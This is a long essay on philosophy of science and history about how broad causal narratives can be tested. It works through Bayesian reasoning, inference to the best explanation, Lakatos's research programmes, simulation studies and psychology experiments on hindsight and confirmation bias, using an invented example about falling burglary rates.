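Induction has the same trouble. Frey (2026), in *The Problem of Induction*, restates David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that defending induction by its past success is itself induction. Frey also retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects the farmer to keep feeding it, until one day the farmer eats it. Frey concludes that extrapolation works only if the reasoner has the right model of the situation, so scientists should examine their models. That is good advice, but examining models means asking which of them accounts better for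 the facts. Daily feeding cannot show whether the farmer is kind or is fattening the chicken, because either farmer would feed it every day. The absence of old chickens on the farm would have been better evidence.

Researchers can still find out how often people who follow a rule reach true conclusions, and that rate may be much higher in physics than in history. Untestability doesn't settle how reliable a rule is.

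Forrester holds that people only guess and criticise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates abduction with a kitchen table covered in crumbs, from which someone infers that a housemate had a midnight snack. Forrester replies that criticism rules out a burglar, who would have ransacked the house, but that this doesn't make the housemate more probable. Ruling out the burglar fits Norton's finding that explanations usually win because their competitors fail. The claim about the housemate is harder to defend. Forrester admits that he might reconsider if he learned that the housemate had interrupted the burglar, so a tidy house makes the burglar hypothesis improbable but doesn't contradict it. If the burglar becomes less probable, the other hypotheses taken together must become more probable, because the probabilities add up to 1.

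### What a loose story gives up

The charge that an author has made a story fit anything is far more serious, and simple arithmetic shows what such an author loses.

Suppose a second town is about to fit new locks in its older streets. Burglary may then fall mainly in those streets, mainly in the other streets, evenly across the town, or not at all. Someone who thinks locks keep burglars out gives the first result a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Someone who thinks burglary depends on community spirit could explain any of the four. If burglary fell mainly in the refitted streets, they would say the fitters' visits had brought the neighbours there together. If it fell mainly in the other streets, they would say people who felt left out had organised patrols. They would explain an even fall by saying the spirit had spread, and no fall by saying it was too weak to begin with.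 This person expects no result more than another, so they give each a probability of 0.25.

If burglary falls mainly in the refitted streets, the likelihood ratio for the lock story over the community story is 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4. After any other result it is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2. Starting from even odds, the probability of the lock story therefore rises to 77 per cent or falls to 17 per cent. The community story becomes more probable only when the lock story's prediction fails. Compared with having no theory and treating the four results as equally probable, the community story has a likelihood ratio of 1 after every result, so no result can support it over having no theory.

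The figure is 0.25 because the probabilities of four exclusive results must add up to 1. Nobody can expect each of the four without contradiction. An author who would say afterwards that whichever result occurred was just what they expected is giving the four results probabilities that add up to more than 1.

A single wrong result does not refute the sharp story. If three towns fit locks and burglary falls mainly in the refitted streets in all three, the odds on the lock story against the community story rise by a factor of about 39. If this happens in only two of the three, the odds still rise by a factor of 2.3. Popper's rule that a theory is false if one of its consequences is false is therefore too strict for most claims about society. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, call the rule plainly inadequate for statistical hypotheses, which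 make some results improbable without excluding them.

Many loose stories are merely vague. Kuukkanen gives Hempel's example of historians who explain an institution's survival by general tendencies, such as people's reluctance to give up positions of power. But people were presumably just as reluctant in institutions that collapsed. Until the historian says how strong the reluctance was and what pressure would have overcome it, the explanation fits survival and collapse equally well.

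The event being explained may also have no fixed boundaries. Wars, revolutions and famines are not standard types in the way chemical elements are, and Roth argues that a narrative partly creates the event it explains. His example is Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews*, which let readers see the Holocaust as a single event by arranging a mass of memoranda and telegrams into one administrative process. Hilberg wrote that when a civil servant first defined "non-Aryan" in a 1933 ordinance, "the fate of European Jewry was sealed". Roth recommends judging such accounts case by case, largely by comparing them with competing narratives.

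Comparison does help, but Roth's argument applies much more to the narrative as a whole than to its parts. Whether the Holocaust began in 1933 depends partly on how one defines it, but the claim that its outcome was already inevitable that year does not. That claim implies that later decisions could have made little difference, and historians have evidence about those decisions.

### Accommodation and repair

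People who write broad narratives usually know the outcome before they start. Fitting a hypothesis to known facts, rather than using it to predict unknown ones, is called accommodation. The likelihood is the same in both cases. If the lock story gives a certain map of burglaries a probability of 60 per cent, it does so whether the investigator thought of the story before or after seeing the map.

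The difference is how the author arrived at the hypothesis. Unlike someone who predicts the map, an author who has already seen it can pick, from many possible stories, one that makes the map probable, and would have picked another if the map had been different. The good fit was guaranteed, so it is no sign that the author is good at finding true stories. The prior should also reflect this choice. If the story is one of twenty that seemed equally plausible beforehand, its prior is at most 5 per cent, however natural it looks once the facts are known.

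The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this difference to judge attempts to repair a failed theory. He thought Popper had ignored how stubborn good scientists are. In a 1973 radio talk, transcribed in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos said that Newton's theory could not properly explain even the moon's motion when Newton published it. He added that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if asked what would make them give up their theory. Scientists protect a hard core of claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, they may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it.

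Lakatos considered such a repair respectable if it led to new facts. An astronomer who supposes that an unknown planet exists can calculate where it should be, and other astronomers can look for it there. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it predicts new facts and degenerating if its supporters only accommodate known ones.

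Lakatos classed Marxism as a degenerating research programme. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. But living standards rose, the revolution came in largely agrarian Russia, and the Soviet Union quarrelled with China. Marxists explained these failures only after they happened.

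Adding an assumption to explain away a failed prediction does not by itself restore a theory's lost support, as the town with the new locks shows. Suppose that burglary does not fall there at all, a result to which the lock theorist had given a probability of 0.05. The theorist now says that a gang moved in just as the fitters finished. If a gang did move in, the probability of no fall was 0.9. But the probability of a gang arriving at that moment was only 0.05, so the probability of a gang arriving and burglary not falling was 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. The original 0.05 already included that possibility, so the odds on the lock story stay at a fifth of what they were before the result.

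Suppose court records show that a gang did arrive that month. Both theorists had thought this equally unlikely, so the discovery alone favours neither. But given the gang, the probability of no fall is 90 per cent under the lock story and still 25 per cent under the community story, which fits anything. The likelihood ratio is now 3.6 in favour of locks. Adding the gang helps the lock story only because the court records are evidence of the gang apart from the failure it was meant to explain.

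Lakatos thought that a research programme may need decades to produce results, and that supporting a degenerating one is not dishonest as long as its record is public. A narrative about one past event, such as a state's collapse, deserves somewhat less patience, because historians can be surprised only by evidence they have not yet read, whereas astronomers will always have new comets to observe.

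### What breadth costs

A broad narrative makes many claims that could be refuted, which Popper would count in its favour. For the same reason, it is unlikely to be true in every detail. If it has eight independent causal links, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.43. That probability can be higher if the links rest on the same records, since they may then be true or false together, but it can never exceed that of the least probable link.

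Van Fraassen argued against inference to the best explanation on the ground that a theory cannot be more probable than one of its parts, because whenever the theory is true, each part is true as well. People tend to admire explanations that tell them a lot. If being informative is what makes an explanation good, we seem to have a reason to believe good explanations less.

A narrative can't be more probable than any of its parts on the same evidence, but historians usually have to choose between different narratives. Evidence can also close most of the gap between a narrative and its parts. Suppose that locks helped to cut a country's burglaries, and that there is an even chance that falling television prices helped too. The story with both causes is then half as probable as the claim that locks helped. Now suppose we learn that burglary halved, which had a probability of 0.6 if both causes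 helped and 0.1 if locks helped but television prices didn't. Given only that locks helped, the halving had a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The story with both causes is now 0.3/0.35, or six-sevenths, as probable as the claim that locks helped, because it better explains how far burglary fell.

A narrative with one false link may still be largely right. If it has eight independent links, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the probability that at least six are true is about 96 per cent. An author who claims only that most of the story is correct is therefore much more likely to be right than one who claims that all of it is, provided that the false links are not the ones that matter most.

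Researchers can also test a narrative's links one by one. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, proposes asking whether each added event makes the outcome more probable, whether the events occurred, and whether there is evidence that events of one kind cause events of the next. Her example is the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's account of how human minds came to differ from those of other apes. Hrdy suggests that an ecological change led our ancestors to share the care of their young, which gave children longer to develop and allowed larger brains to evolve. Studies of living monkeys support the claim that shared care makes animals more tolerant of sharing food, but showing that human ancestors adopted shared care requires separate evidence.

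Farrell is also right that a story's consistency is only a reason to consider it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives some weight to producing a coherent account of something very complex. But a skilled writer can make a false story coherent, and it takes evidence for the links to make the whole story more probable. If tests raise the probability of each of the eight links from 0.9 to 0.98, the probability that all are true rises from 0.43 to 0.85.

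### Speculating and checking

Some links in a narrative will always be conjecture. Defenders of speculation in the historical sciences argue that a conjectured connection between two well-established events suggests where to look for evidence. For example, a researcher studying a fall in burglary has little reason to check what burglars stole until somebody suggests that televisions had become too cheap to be worth taking. Popper, too, allowed that untestable ideas may grow into testable theories, and cited the ancient Greek philosopher Empedocles, who imagined evolution by trial and error. Hempel's definition of a sketch likewise includes a direction for further research. These are good reasons to propose a speculative narrative, but not to believe it before somebody has looked for the evidence.

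Comparing rival narratives with Bayes's rule is not a sufficient test either. Gelman and Shalizi point out that all the models used in social science are false, if only because they simplify. When none of the models being compared is true, updating on more data tends to shift belief towards the one that fits the data best, which may still be badly wrong about what the researcher wants to know.

They recommend checking a model as well as using it to update beliefs. The researcher fits the model, simulates data from it, and looks for systematic differences between the simulated and real data. In their work on American elections, their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, and graphs showed that it did not fit the data. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi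 than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

Gelman had a similar experience in a study of redistricting, the redrawing of electoral district boundaries. The usual model assumed that redistricting shifts every state's election results by the same amount towards one party. A graph again showed a poor fit. The main effect of redistricting turned out to be a reduction in partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured. The failed check led to a different conclusion as well as a better fit, and nobody needed a rival model to see that the first one was wrong.

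Lakatos said that there is no refutation without a better theory. Gelman and Shalizi disagree, noting that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. For narratives, Gelman and Shalizi seem right about detecting errors, since a historian can show that a causal link is false without having a replacement. Lakatos's remark better describes what happens after an error is found, because people rarely abandon a story about something they want explained until they have another.

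Passing a test supports a causal story only if a false story would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi take this idea, which they call the severity of a test, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. By that standard, a drop confined to forced entries is a more severe test of the lock story than a lower burglary total, which is a weak one.

### What the author has to state

In the invented narrative of the thirty-year fall in burglary, richer households bought locks, televisions became cheap, fewer boys took up burglary, and fewer still learned it from them. To make this narrative refutable, its author first has to specify what fell, by how much and between which years. Otherwise, the author could switch from police figures to household surveys and make a failed narrative appear to succeed.

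The author then has to state each link as a separate claim and name an observation that would be improbable if the claim were true and probable under a rival. If fewer teenage boys were taking up burglary, the average age of arrested burglars should have risen. A fall in that age would count heavily against the claim, unless the police had changed whom they arrested, and the author should mention that possibility in advance. Popper likewise wrote that investigators must lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand. An author who does so before opening the arrest records has made a retrodiction, a prediction about a past fact the author does not yet know.

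The author also has to make clear which links the narrative depends on. Locks might still explain much of the fall in burglary even if burglars went on stealing televisions after prices collapsed. But if as many boys as ever took up burglary, the narrative no longer explains why the fall continued into the next generation. The author should then say so rather than add a new cause supported only by the fact that burglary kept falling.

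## Proofs and simulations: does explaining well make a claim more probable?

An author who has stated each link of a narrative, and named the observations that would count against it, can assign the whole at least a rough prior and likelihood. Bayes's rule then gives the narrative's probability. If two narratives come out equally probable, but one is simpler or ties the facts together better, should that one be considered more probable? Norton concluded from famous scientific cases that being a good explanation gives a hypothesis no support of its own. Other philosophers have tried to answer the question with proofs and computer simulations.

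Nobody doubts that good explanations are often probable. Locks explained the map of burglaries better than arrests did because they made the map more probable, and the likelihood already accounts for this. The dispute is over whether the better explanation should get extra probability beyond that.

### The bonus and the bets

In 1989 van Fraassen posed a dilemma for anyone who gives a claim extra probability because it explains well. If explaining well changes nothing once the prior and likelihood are fixed, inference to the best explanation merely repeats Bayes's rule. If it changes something, the reasoner will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

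Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind, and Douven made it precise. The reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and calculates for each:

new P(Hi) = ( P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) + bi ) / S

Here bi is a fixed bonus, c, for the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, and zero for the others. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. Dividing by S, the sum of the bracketed figures for all the hypotheses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If c is zero, this is Bayes's rule.

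Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, applies the rule to an urn of three balls. The urn holds either two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet, and the reasoner thinks these equally probable. The reasoner draws a violet ball. Prior times likelihood is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for a mostly violet urn and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for a mostly green one, so Bayes's rule gives "mostly violet" a probability of 2/3. "Mostly violet" is also the better explanation, because it made a violet ball more likely. Adding a bonus of 1/6 raises its figure to 1/2 and the sum of the two figures, S, to 2/3, so its probability becomes 3/4.

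A bookmaker can exploit this. Before the draw, the bookmaker asks the reasoner to sell a ticket that pays £24 if the ball drawn has the urn's majority colour. Two balls in three have that colour, so the reasoner thinks £16 a fair price and sells. After the draw, whichever colour appears, the bonus rule gives a probability of 3/4 that it is the majority colour. The reasoner now values the ticket at £18 and buys it back at that price, losing £2 for certain. Somebody who followed Bayes's rule would still value the ticket at £16.

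Van Fraassen learned this argument from the philosopher David Lewis, who proved that such a set of bets exists against anyone who plans to change their beliefs by a rule other than Bayes's. Historians don't take bets on their theories, but a historian who planned to change beliefs this way would still be inconsistent, because they would put two different prices on the same bet and know in advance that they would do so.

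Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a gain elsewhere might outweigh the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gain might be reaching the truth sooner. Douven also showed in 1999 that a reasoner can reach the bonus rule's conclusions by Bayes's rule, and so avoid the bets, by starting from different probabilities. Pettigrew calculates that, in the urn example, the reasoner would have to believe that a mostly violet urn yields a violet ball three times in four, while knowing that only two of its three balls are violet. This belief is absurd for an urn, but much less so for a social change whose chances nobody knows.

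The bonus can also make the order of the evidence matter. Under Bayes's rule, taking in the evidence piece by piece gives the same result as taking it in all at once. Suppose the reasoner puts the violet ball back and then draws a green one. The two draws cancel out, and Bayes's rule returns the probabilities to 1/2 each. But if the bonus goes each time to the best explanation of the newest ball, the reasoner ends up giving "mostly green" 4/7, and would have given "mostly violet" 4/7 had the balls come in the other order. Douven avoids this by awarding the bonus on the total evidence. A historian who gave a story a new bonus for each document it explained would be making the mistake Douven avoids, because the order in which documents are read is no evidence about the past.

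### Faster to the truth, at a price

Douven's case for the bonus rests on simulated coin tosses. The simulated reasoners start by giving equal probability to eleven hypotheses about a coin's chance of heads: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each possible coin, Douven generated 1,000 series of 500 tosses. One reasoner updated by Bayes's rule after every toss and another used the bonus. Douven then compared at which toss each was most likely to first give the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9, and at which toss each was most likely to do so for good. The reasoner with the bonus was faster on both measures for every coin.

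The bonus goes to whichever hypothesis currently fits the tosses best. If that is the true hypothesis, its probability passes 0.9 earlier, but the bonus also raises confidence in a false hypothesis when a lucky run of tosses has put it ahead.

Pettigrew objects that Douven's measure of speed can give terrible rules good scores. Suppose a reasoner waits for ten tosses, becomes certain that the chance of heads equals the share of heads so far, and never changes their mind again. If they are ever right, they are right at the tenth toss, so on this measure they beat both of Douven's reasoners. But with a fair coin they would be wrong about three times in four, whenever the ten tosses didn't give exactly five heads.

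Douven also compared accuracy, using the Brier score, which penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the truth. Over series of 1,000 tosses, he checked the two reasoners at five points between the 100th toss and the last. The reasoner with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate, especially when the coin was heavily biased. But it beat the reasoner who used Bayes's rule by small margins and lost by large ones.

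The urn example shows the same pattern on a small scale. The reasoner draws the majority colour two times in three. Bayes's rule then gives the true hypothesis a probability of 2/3, for a penalty of 0.11, and the bonus rule gives it 3/4, for a penalty of 0.06. In the other third of draws, the penalty is 0.44 under Bayes's rule and 0.56 under the bonus rule. The bonus rule therefore does better in most draws but has a higher average penalty, 0.229 against 0.222.

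Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate than the alternative most of the time. Pettigrew objects with the example of a drug that has three equally probable effects: a very small improvement, a small improvement, and a disaster far worse than the disease. Taking the drug is better than not taking it two times in three, but nobody should take it. This objection seems right for anyone who will act on their beliefs. A government that is very confident in the wrong explanation of a crime wave may spend heavily on the wrong remedy for years.

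Pettigrew supports this with theorems that extend earlier work by other philosophers. Judged by the reasoner's own prior, a plan to follow Bayes's rule leads on average to decisions at least as good, and beliefs at least as accurate, as any other plan. And for every other plan, some combination of a prior and Bayes's rule would be more accurate overall however the world turned out. Because the first result is judged by the reasoner's own prior, another rule may in fact do better if that prior is bad. Pettigrew answers that someone who knows their prior is bad should correct it and then follow Bayes's rule, while someone who doesn't know has no way to tell which other rule would help.

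A bonus for explaining well may help groups more than lone reasoners. Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, simulated agents who each tossed a coin with the same unknown bias and updated on the results. Each agent then averaged their own probabilities with those of agents whose views were close enough to theirs, and repeated the process. They varied the size of the bonus and how close a view had to be to count. In general, agents with a bonus reached the truth faster and also had better Brier scores, whereas the bonus had worsened the lone reasoner's scores.

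The averaging may be partly responsible. Suppose two people begin with even odds and each finds separate evidence that favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1. Each now thinks it 80 per cent probable, so their average is also 80 per cent. But their combined evidence favours the hypothesis by 16 to 1, which makes it 94 per cent probable. Agents who average their opinions are therefore too cautious as a group, and a bonus that makes them overconfident as individuals could offset this. If so, pooling the evidence instead of the opinions would be a better remedy, and better advice for historians, who can read one another's sources.

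### When the best answers contradict each other

People explain the same event at several levels. They may explain an invasion by the beliefs of the politicians who ordered it or by an old quarrel between the two countries. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, shows that the best explanation at one level can contradict the best explanation at another.

His example uses four urns with four balls each. The first has no black balls, the second has two, the third three and the fourth four. Somebody secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they choose at random between the first and fourth urns, and if it lands tails, between the second and third. They put the chosen urn in front of you and you draw a black ball. The fourth urn best explains this, since all its balls are black. Tails explains it better than heads, since the probability of a black ball was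 5/8 after tails and 1/2 after heads. But the fourth urn could have been chosen only after heads, so the two explanations can't both be true.

Bayes's rule gives both the fourth urn and heads a probability of 4/9, as it should, because the two claims are equivalent after a black ball. With a bonus of 1/8 for the best explanation at each level, the fourth urn gets 6/11 and heads gets 4/11. The reasoner now considers one of two equivalent claims more probable than not and the other less. Even Kuipers's cautious conclusion, that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals, leads to a contradiction here, because tails cannot be closer to the truth than heads if the fourth urn is closer than the other urns.

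Suppose a jury in a murder trial initially thinks four stories equally probable: Plum killed in self-defence without planning it, Plum killed for money and planned it, Green killed in self-defence and planned it, and Green killed for money without planning it. The killer uses a revolver in every story but the last. When the jury learns that the killer used a revolver, the first three stories remain, still equally probable. Plum is the killer in two of them, self-defence is the motive in two, and the killing was planned in two, so each of these answers has probability 2/3. A juror who accepts the most probable answer to each question will conclude that Plum planned the killing and did it in self-defence, which happens in none of the stories.

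Writers of broad narratives run this risk constantly, because they usually choose the best explanation for each stage and then join the stages together. One remedy is to apply the bonus only to complete stories. Climenhaga objects that nobody can write out every complete story in practice, and that people want explanations of particular things. His objection defeats the bonus as a general rule, but a writer can still set out two or three rival narratives in full and check that the parts of each fit together.

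### When the frequencies are known

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that once we know the observation, a hypothesis's explanatory merit is no further evidence that the hypothesis is true. In their example, we know that a patient has lung cancer and that some proportion of lung-cancer patients, say 85 per cent, smoked. The probability that this patient smoked is then 85 per cent, and it stays at 85 per cent when we learn that smoking, if the patient did smoke, would explain the cancer. In symbols, if H is the hypothesis, O the observation and X the fact that H would explain O if both were true, then P(H | O and X) = P(H | O).

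In their 2014 reply, Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accepted the equation for cases with known frequencies, but argued that explanation can add weight to the evidence and so make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to move when new facts arrive. They thought that understanding why a pattern holds can steady a probability much as a larger sample does. An investigator who has found a pattern in 7 towns out of 10 gives it a probability of 70 per cent, and so does one who has found it in 70 out of 100. If the next five towns lack the pattern, the first investigator's figure falls to 47 per cent and the second's only to 67 per cent.

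Resilience is valuable, but it isn't a higher probability, so Roche and Sober's point stands wherever the frequencies are known. Their hypothesis was that the patient smoked, and a researcher can count the smokers among other patients. But someone writing a broad narrative usually knows that the supposed cause was present and wants to know whether it produced the effect. Nobody can count how often locks caused a fall in burglary without first explaining each fall. McCain and Poston also denied that the equation always holds where there are no frequency data, and there are none for nearly all the large changes that narratives explain.

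### Explanation as a guide to the inputs

Lipton, Samir Okasha, Timothy McGrew and Dellsén have proposed ways to reconcile explanatory reasoning with Bayes's rule without adding a bonus for good explanations. The rule requires priors and likelihoods, which probability theory doesn't supply. When nobody can calculate them, people can estimate them by considering how well a hypothesis would explain the facts.

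The 60 per cent likelihood for the burglary map came from this kind of reasoning. No table gives the probability of such a map if locks caused the fall. An investigator has to imagine burglars trying doors in the older streets, failing, and either giving up or moving a few streets away, and then judge how concentrated the fall would be. We judge priors in a similar way. Cabrera points out that one explanatory virtue, fitting well with what we already know, is simply a high prior. When a bottle of beer is missing from his fridge, he prefers the hypothesis that his wife drank it to the hypothesis that aliens did.

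People who disagree can also use the two inputs to find out where they differ. Pettigrew and a childhood friend, Robert, once saw a shadow leave a bathroom they thought was empty. Pettigrew decided they had failed to notice Robert's mother going in, and Robert decided it was a ghost. Robert may have thought ghosts much more probable to begin with than Pettigrew did, or he may have thought a ghost would behave just like that. Changing his mind would take different evidence in each case.

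Some explanatory virtues that seem to deserve a bonus are already included in the likelihood. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, split the likelihood into how well an explanation predicts each fact separately and how well it predicts that the facts will occur together. Suppose two stories each give a probability of 0.5 to a fall in forced entries and 0.5 to a fall concentrated in the refitted streets. One story treats these as unrelated, so it gives the pair 0.25, while the lock story links them and gives the pair 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1.6 in favour of locks, purely because of that link. A further bonus for linking the facts would count the same merit twice. Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, goes further and suggests that Bayesianism and inference to the best explanation agree because they capture largely the same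 considerations.

Double counting is also the main danger in letting explanation guide the prior. In the burglary case the prior odds of locks to arrests were 1 to 3, and the map multiplied them by 6, giving 2 to 1. If the investigator had first raised the prior odds to 1 to 1 because locks explained the map so well, they would have used the map twice and ended at 6 to 1. Explanatory judgements belong in the prior only if they rest on something other than the evidence later used to update it.

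The compromise of letting explanation guide the choice of priors is also vaguer than it sounds. Douven asks whether a Bayesian who already gives the best explanations high priors, for no reason at all, should lower them to match those of someone who reasons from explanation, raise them, or leave them alone. Jonathan Weisberg proposed using explanation to decide how to divide up the possibilities before spreading probability evenly over them, but he admitted that this doesn't go very far, since nobody has specified how to weigh one division against another. The proposal fits what careful investigators do, but it gives two of them no way to settle a disagreement about a prior, so they have to look for evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh it.

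### A test on simulated markets

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, moved the contest from coins to something closer to social science, an agent-based model. Such models simulate many separate actors following rules so that researchers can see what emerges. In this model, by the economists Brock and Hommes, traders in an asset switch between four strategies. De Pretis and colleagues left two numbers in one strategy unknown, one for how strongly its users follow trends and one for their bias. Each could take 17 values, which made 289 hypotheses, all equally probable at the start.

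They ran the model 10,000 times under each hypothesis to estimate the likelihoods. They then treated five hypotheses in turn as true, under two settings of the other numbers, and scored each updating method on how close its probabilities came to the truth and on how well it forecast prices. That made 20 scenarios. They gave every hypothesis credit in proportion to how well it explained the evidence, by several measures, instead of using Douven's single bonus. The method that scored a hypothesis by P(E | H) × P(H | E) came first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, and Bayes's rule came first in three.

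When the priors are equal, that score is proportional to the square of the likelihood, so the method gives the same result as applying Bayes's rule to the same evidence twice. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1 and equal priors, Bayes's rule gives the better hypothesis a probability of 86 per cent, and the squared version gives it 97 per cent. Counting evidence twice is normally a mistake, but the design of the test probably helped the method succeed. For each true hypothesis, De Pretis and colleagues used as evidence the outcome that hypothesis produced most often. This left out the unlucky outcomes, on which an overconfident reasoner does badly. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the theorems, which average over lucky and unlucky evidence.

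Most of the differences were small. In one scenario the distance from the truth fell from 0.974 under Bayes's rule to 0.964, and in one with a larger improvement it fell from 0.767 to 0.677. All the methods ranked the same hypothesis first every time, and it was the true one in only two cases out of ten. The winning method came last in some scenarios. De Pretis and colleagues conclude that sweeping claims for either side are unjustified, and note that they tested only one family of models and used no real-world data.

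### From coins to one-time events

In all these simulations the true hypothesis is on the list, so the problem of choosing the best of a bad lot cannot arise. The likelihoods are also known, or the researcher can estimate them by running the model thousands of times. A historian has neither advantage, so the true cause may be unlisted and the likelihoods may be misjudged. A bonus for the best available explanation makes both problems worse, because it adds confidence in the explanation where these errors would matter most.

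Repetition matters even more. The coin keeps the same bias for 500 tosses, so a reasoner who favors the wrong hypothesis at the twentieth toss has hundreds more tosses in which to correct the mistake. Evidence about a state's collapse comes from a limited number of documents, many copied from one another, and may never correct an early mistake. Researchers can also score a simulated reasoner and adjust the size of the bonus until it works well. They can't do this for explanations of revolutions, because nobody has a list of revolutions with their true causes.

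The objections to giving good explanations a probability bonus apply better to one-time social changes than the bonus's successes do. The betting argument works for a single draw from an urn, and Climenhaga's contradiction needs only one piece of evidence and two levels of explanation. Pettigrew's theorems don't require repetition either, but they rely on the reasoner's prior, which may be little more than a guess for a one-time change.

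If the burglary investigator considers only locks and arrests, the map makes locks 67 per cent probable by Bayes's rule, and a bonus of 0.1 for explaining well would raise that to 77 per cent. If the real cause was the new gates across the alleys, which nobody has mentioned, the bonus makes the investigator 10 points more confident in a false explanation. Burglary in those streets will not fall a second time, so there will be no repeat to reveal the mistake.

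## Psychological experiments on explanation and confirmation bias

Douven simulated reasoners that gave extra probability to whichever hypothesis best explained the evidence. Real people seem to do something similar without being told to, and psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. Critics of broad causal narratives cite these studies as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. On this view, an author who has come up with an explanation for a fall in crime can no longer judge it fairly.

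### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, asked Stanford undergraduates to work out how a liking for risk relates to success as a firefighter. Each student read about one successful and one failed firefighter, along with each man's answers to questions that offered a risky and a cautious choice. For half the students the successful man had chosen the risky options, and for the other half the cautious ones. When the students then wrote explanations of the relationship, those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a firefighter braving the flames to save a family while a timid colleague stood by. Those who had read about a successful cautious man often described a firefighter who weighed the dangers before acting.

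The experimenters then told two-thirds of these students that the evidence was fictitious and that other students had received evidence for the opposite conclusion. All of them estimated how much more often successful firefighters make risky choices than unsuccessful firefighters do. Among students who still trusted the evidence, the average was 52 percentage points if they had read about the successful firefighter who was bold and minus 14 if they had read about the one who was cautious. Among students who knew the evidence was invented, the averages were 36 and minus 1. A control group that had seen neither case averaged 26.

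This first experiment, with 70 students, had no group that learned the evidence was fictitious without first writing an explanation. A second experiment, with 60 students, included such a group. On one measure, students predicted how good and bad firefighters would answer five new questions. The gap between students who had seen opposite evidence was 81 points when they were not told it was fictitious, 36 points when they were told without having written an explanation, and 68 points when they were told after writing one. The belief partly survived in both cases, but much more of it survived when students had explained it.

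Anderson and colleagues concede that some persistence of belief can be reasonable, because an invented case may draw attention to a real mechanism, such as the danger of hesitating at a fire. But chance decided which invented case each student saw, and the two groups ended up with very different beliefs, so they cannot both have learned the truth.

Derek Koehler's survey *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or merely imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argued that they temporarily assume the hypothesis and ask how well it would account for the evidence, neglecting the alternatives as they do. Any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true should therefore raise confidence in it.

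Peirce's schema requires a reasoner to suppose A in order to judge that C would be a matter of course if A were true. Peirce thought this step justified only a suspicion, but on Koehler's account, supposing A makes the reasoner more confident than a suspicion warrants. Readers are affected too, since Tešić and Hahn note that people become more confident in an event or phenomenon when someone else supplies an explanation for it.

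### Knowing how things turned out

A historian usually knows the outcome before explaining it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects judgement. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few, but they fought well in mountains that the British commanders did not understand. Some students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Others read an additional sentence reporting one of the four as the true result. Each group had 20 students, and three of the four reports were false.

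| Outcome | Average estimate, no outcome reported | Average estimate by students told this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The last column adds up to about 170 per cent, although only one of the outcomes could occur. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 11 points, which roughly doubled the odds.

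The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won gave a relevance rating of 5.8 to the detail that British officers learned caution only after defeats, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. This bears on narratives more directly than the probabilities do, because an author has to select a few facts from thousands, and the selected facts then look like evidence for the story.

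Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from an outcome. For example, someone who had studied several similar wars could properly learn from one more. But in another experiment, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they didn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known without it.

Attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers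 have found the bias in many other experimental and real-world settings. The general tendency therefore seems well supported, but the size of the effect in the 1975 vignettes is not reliable.

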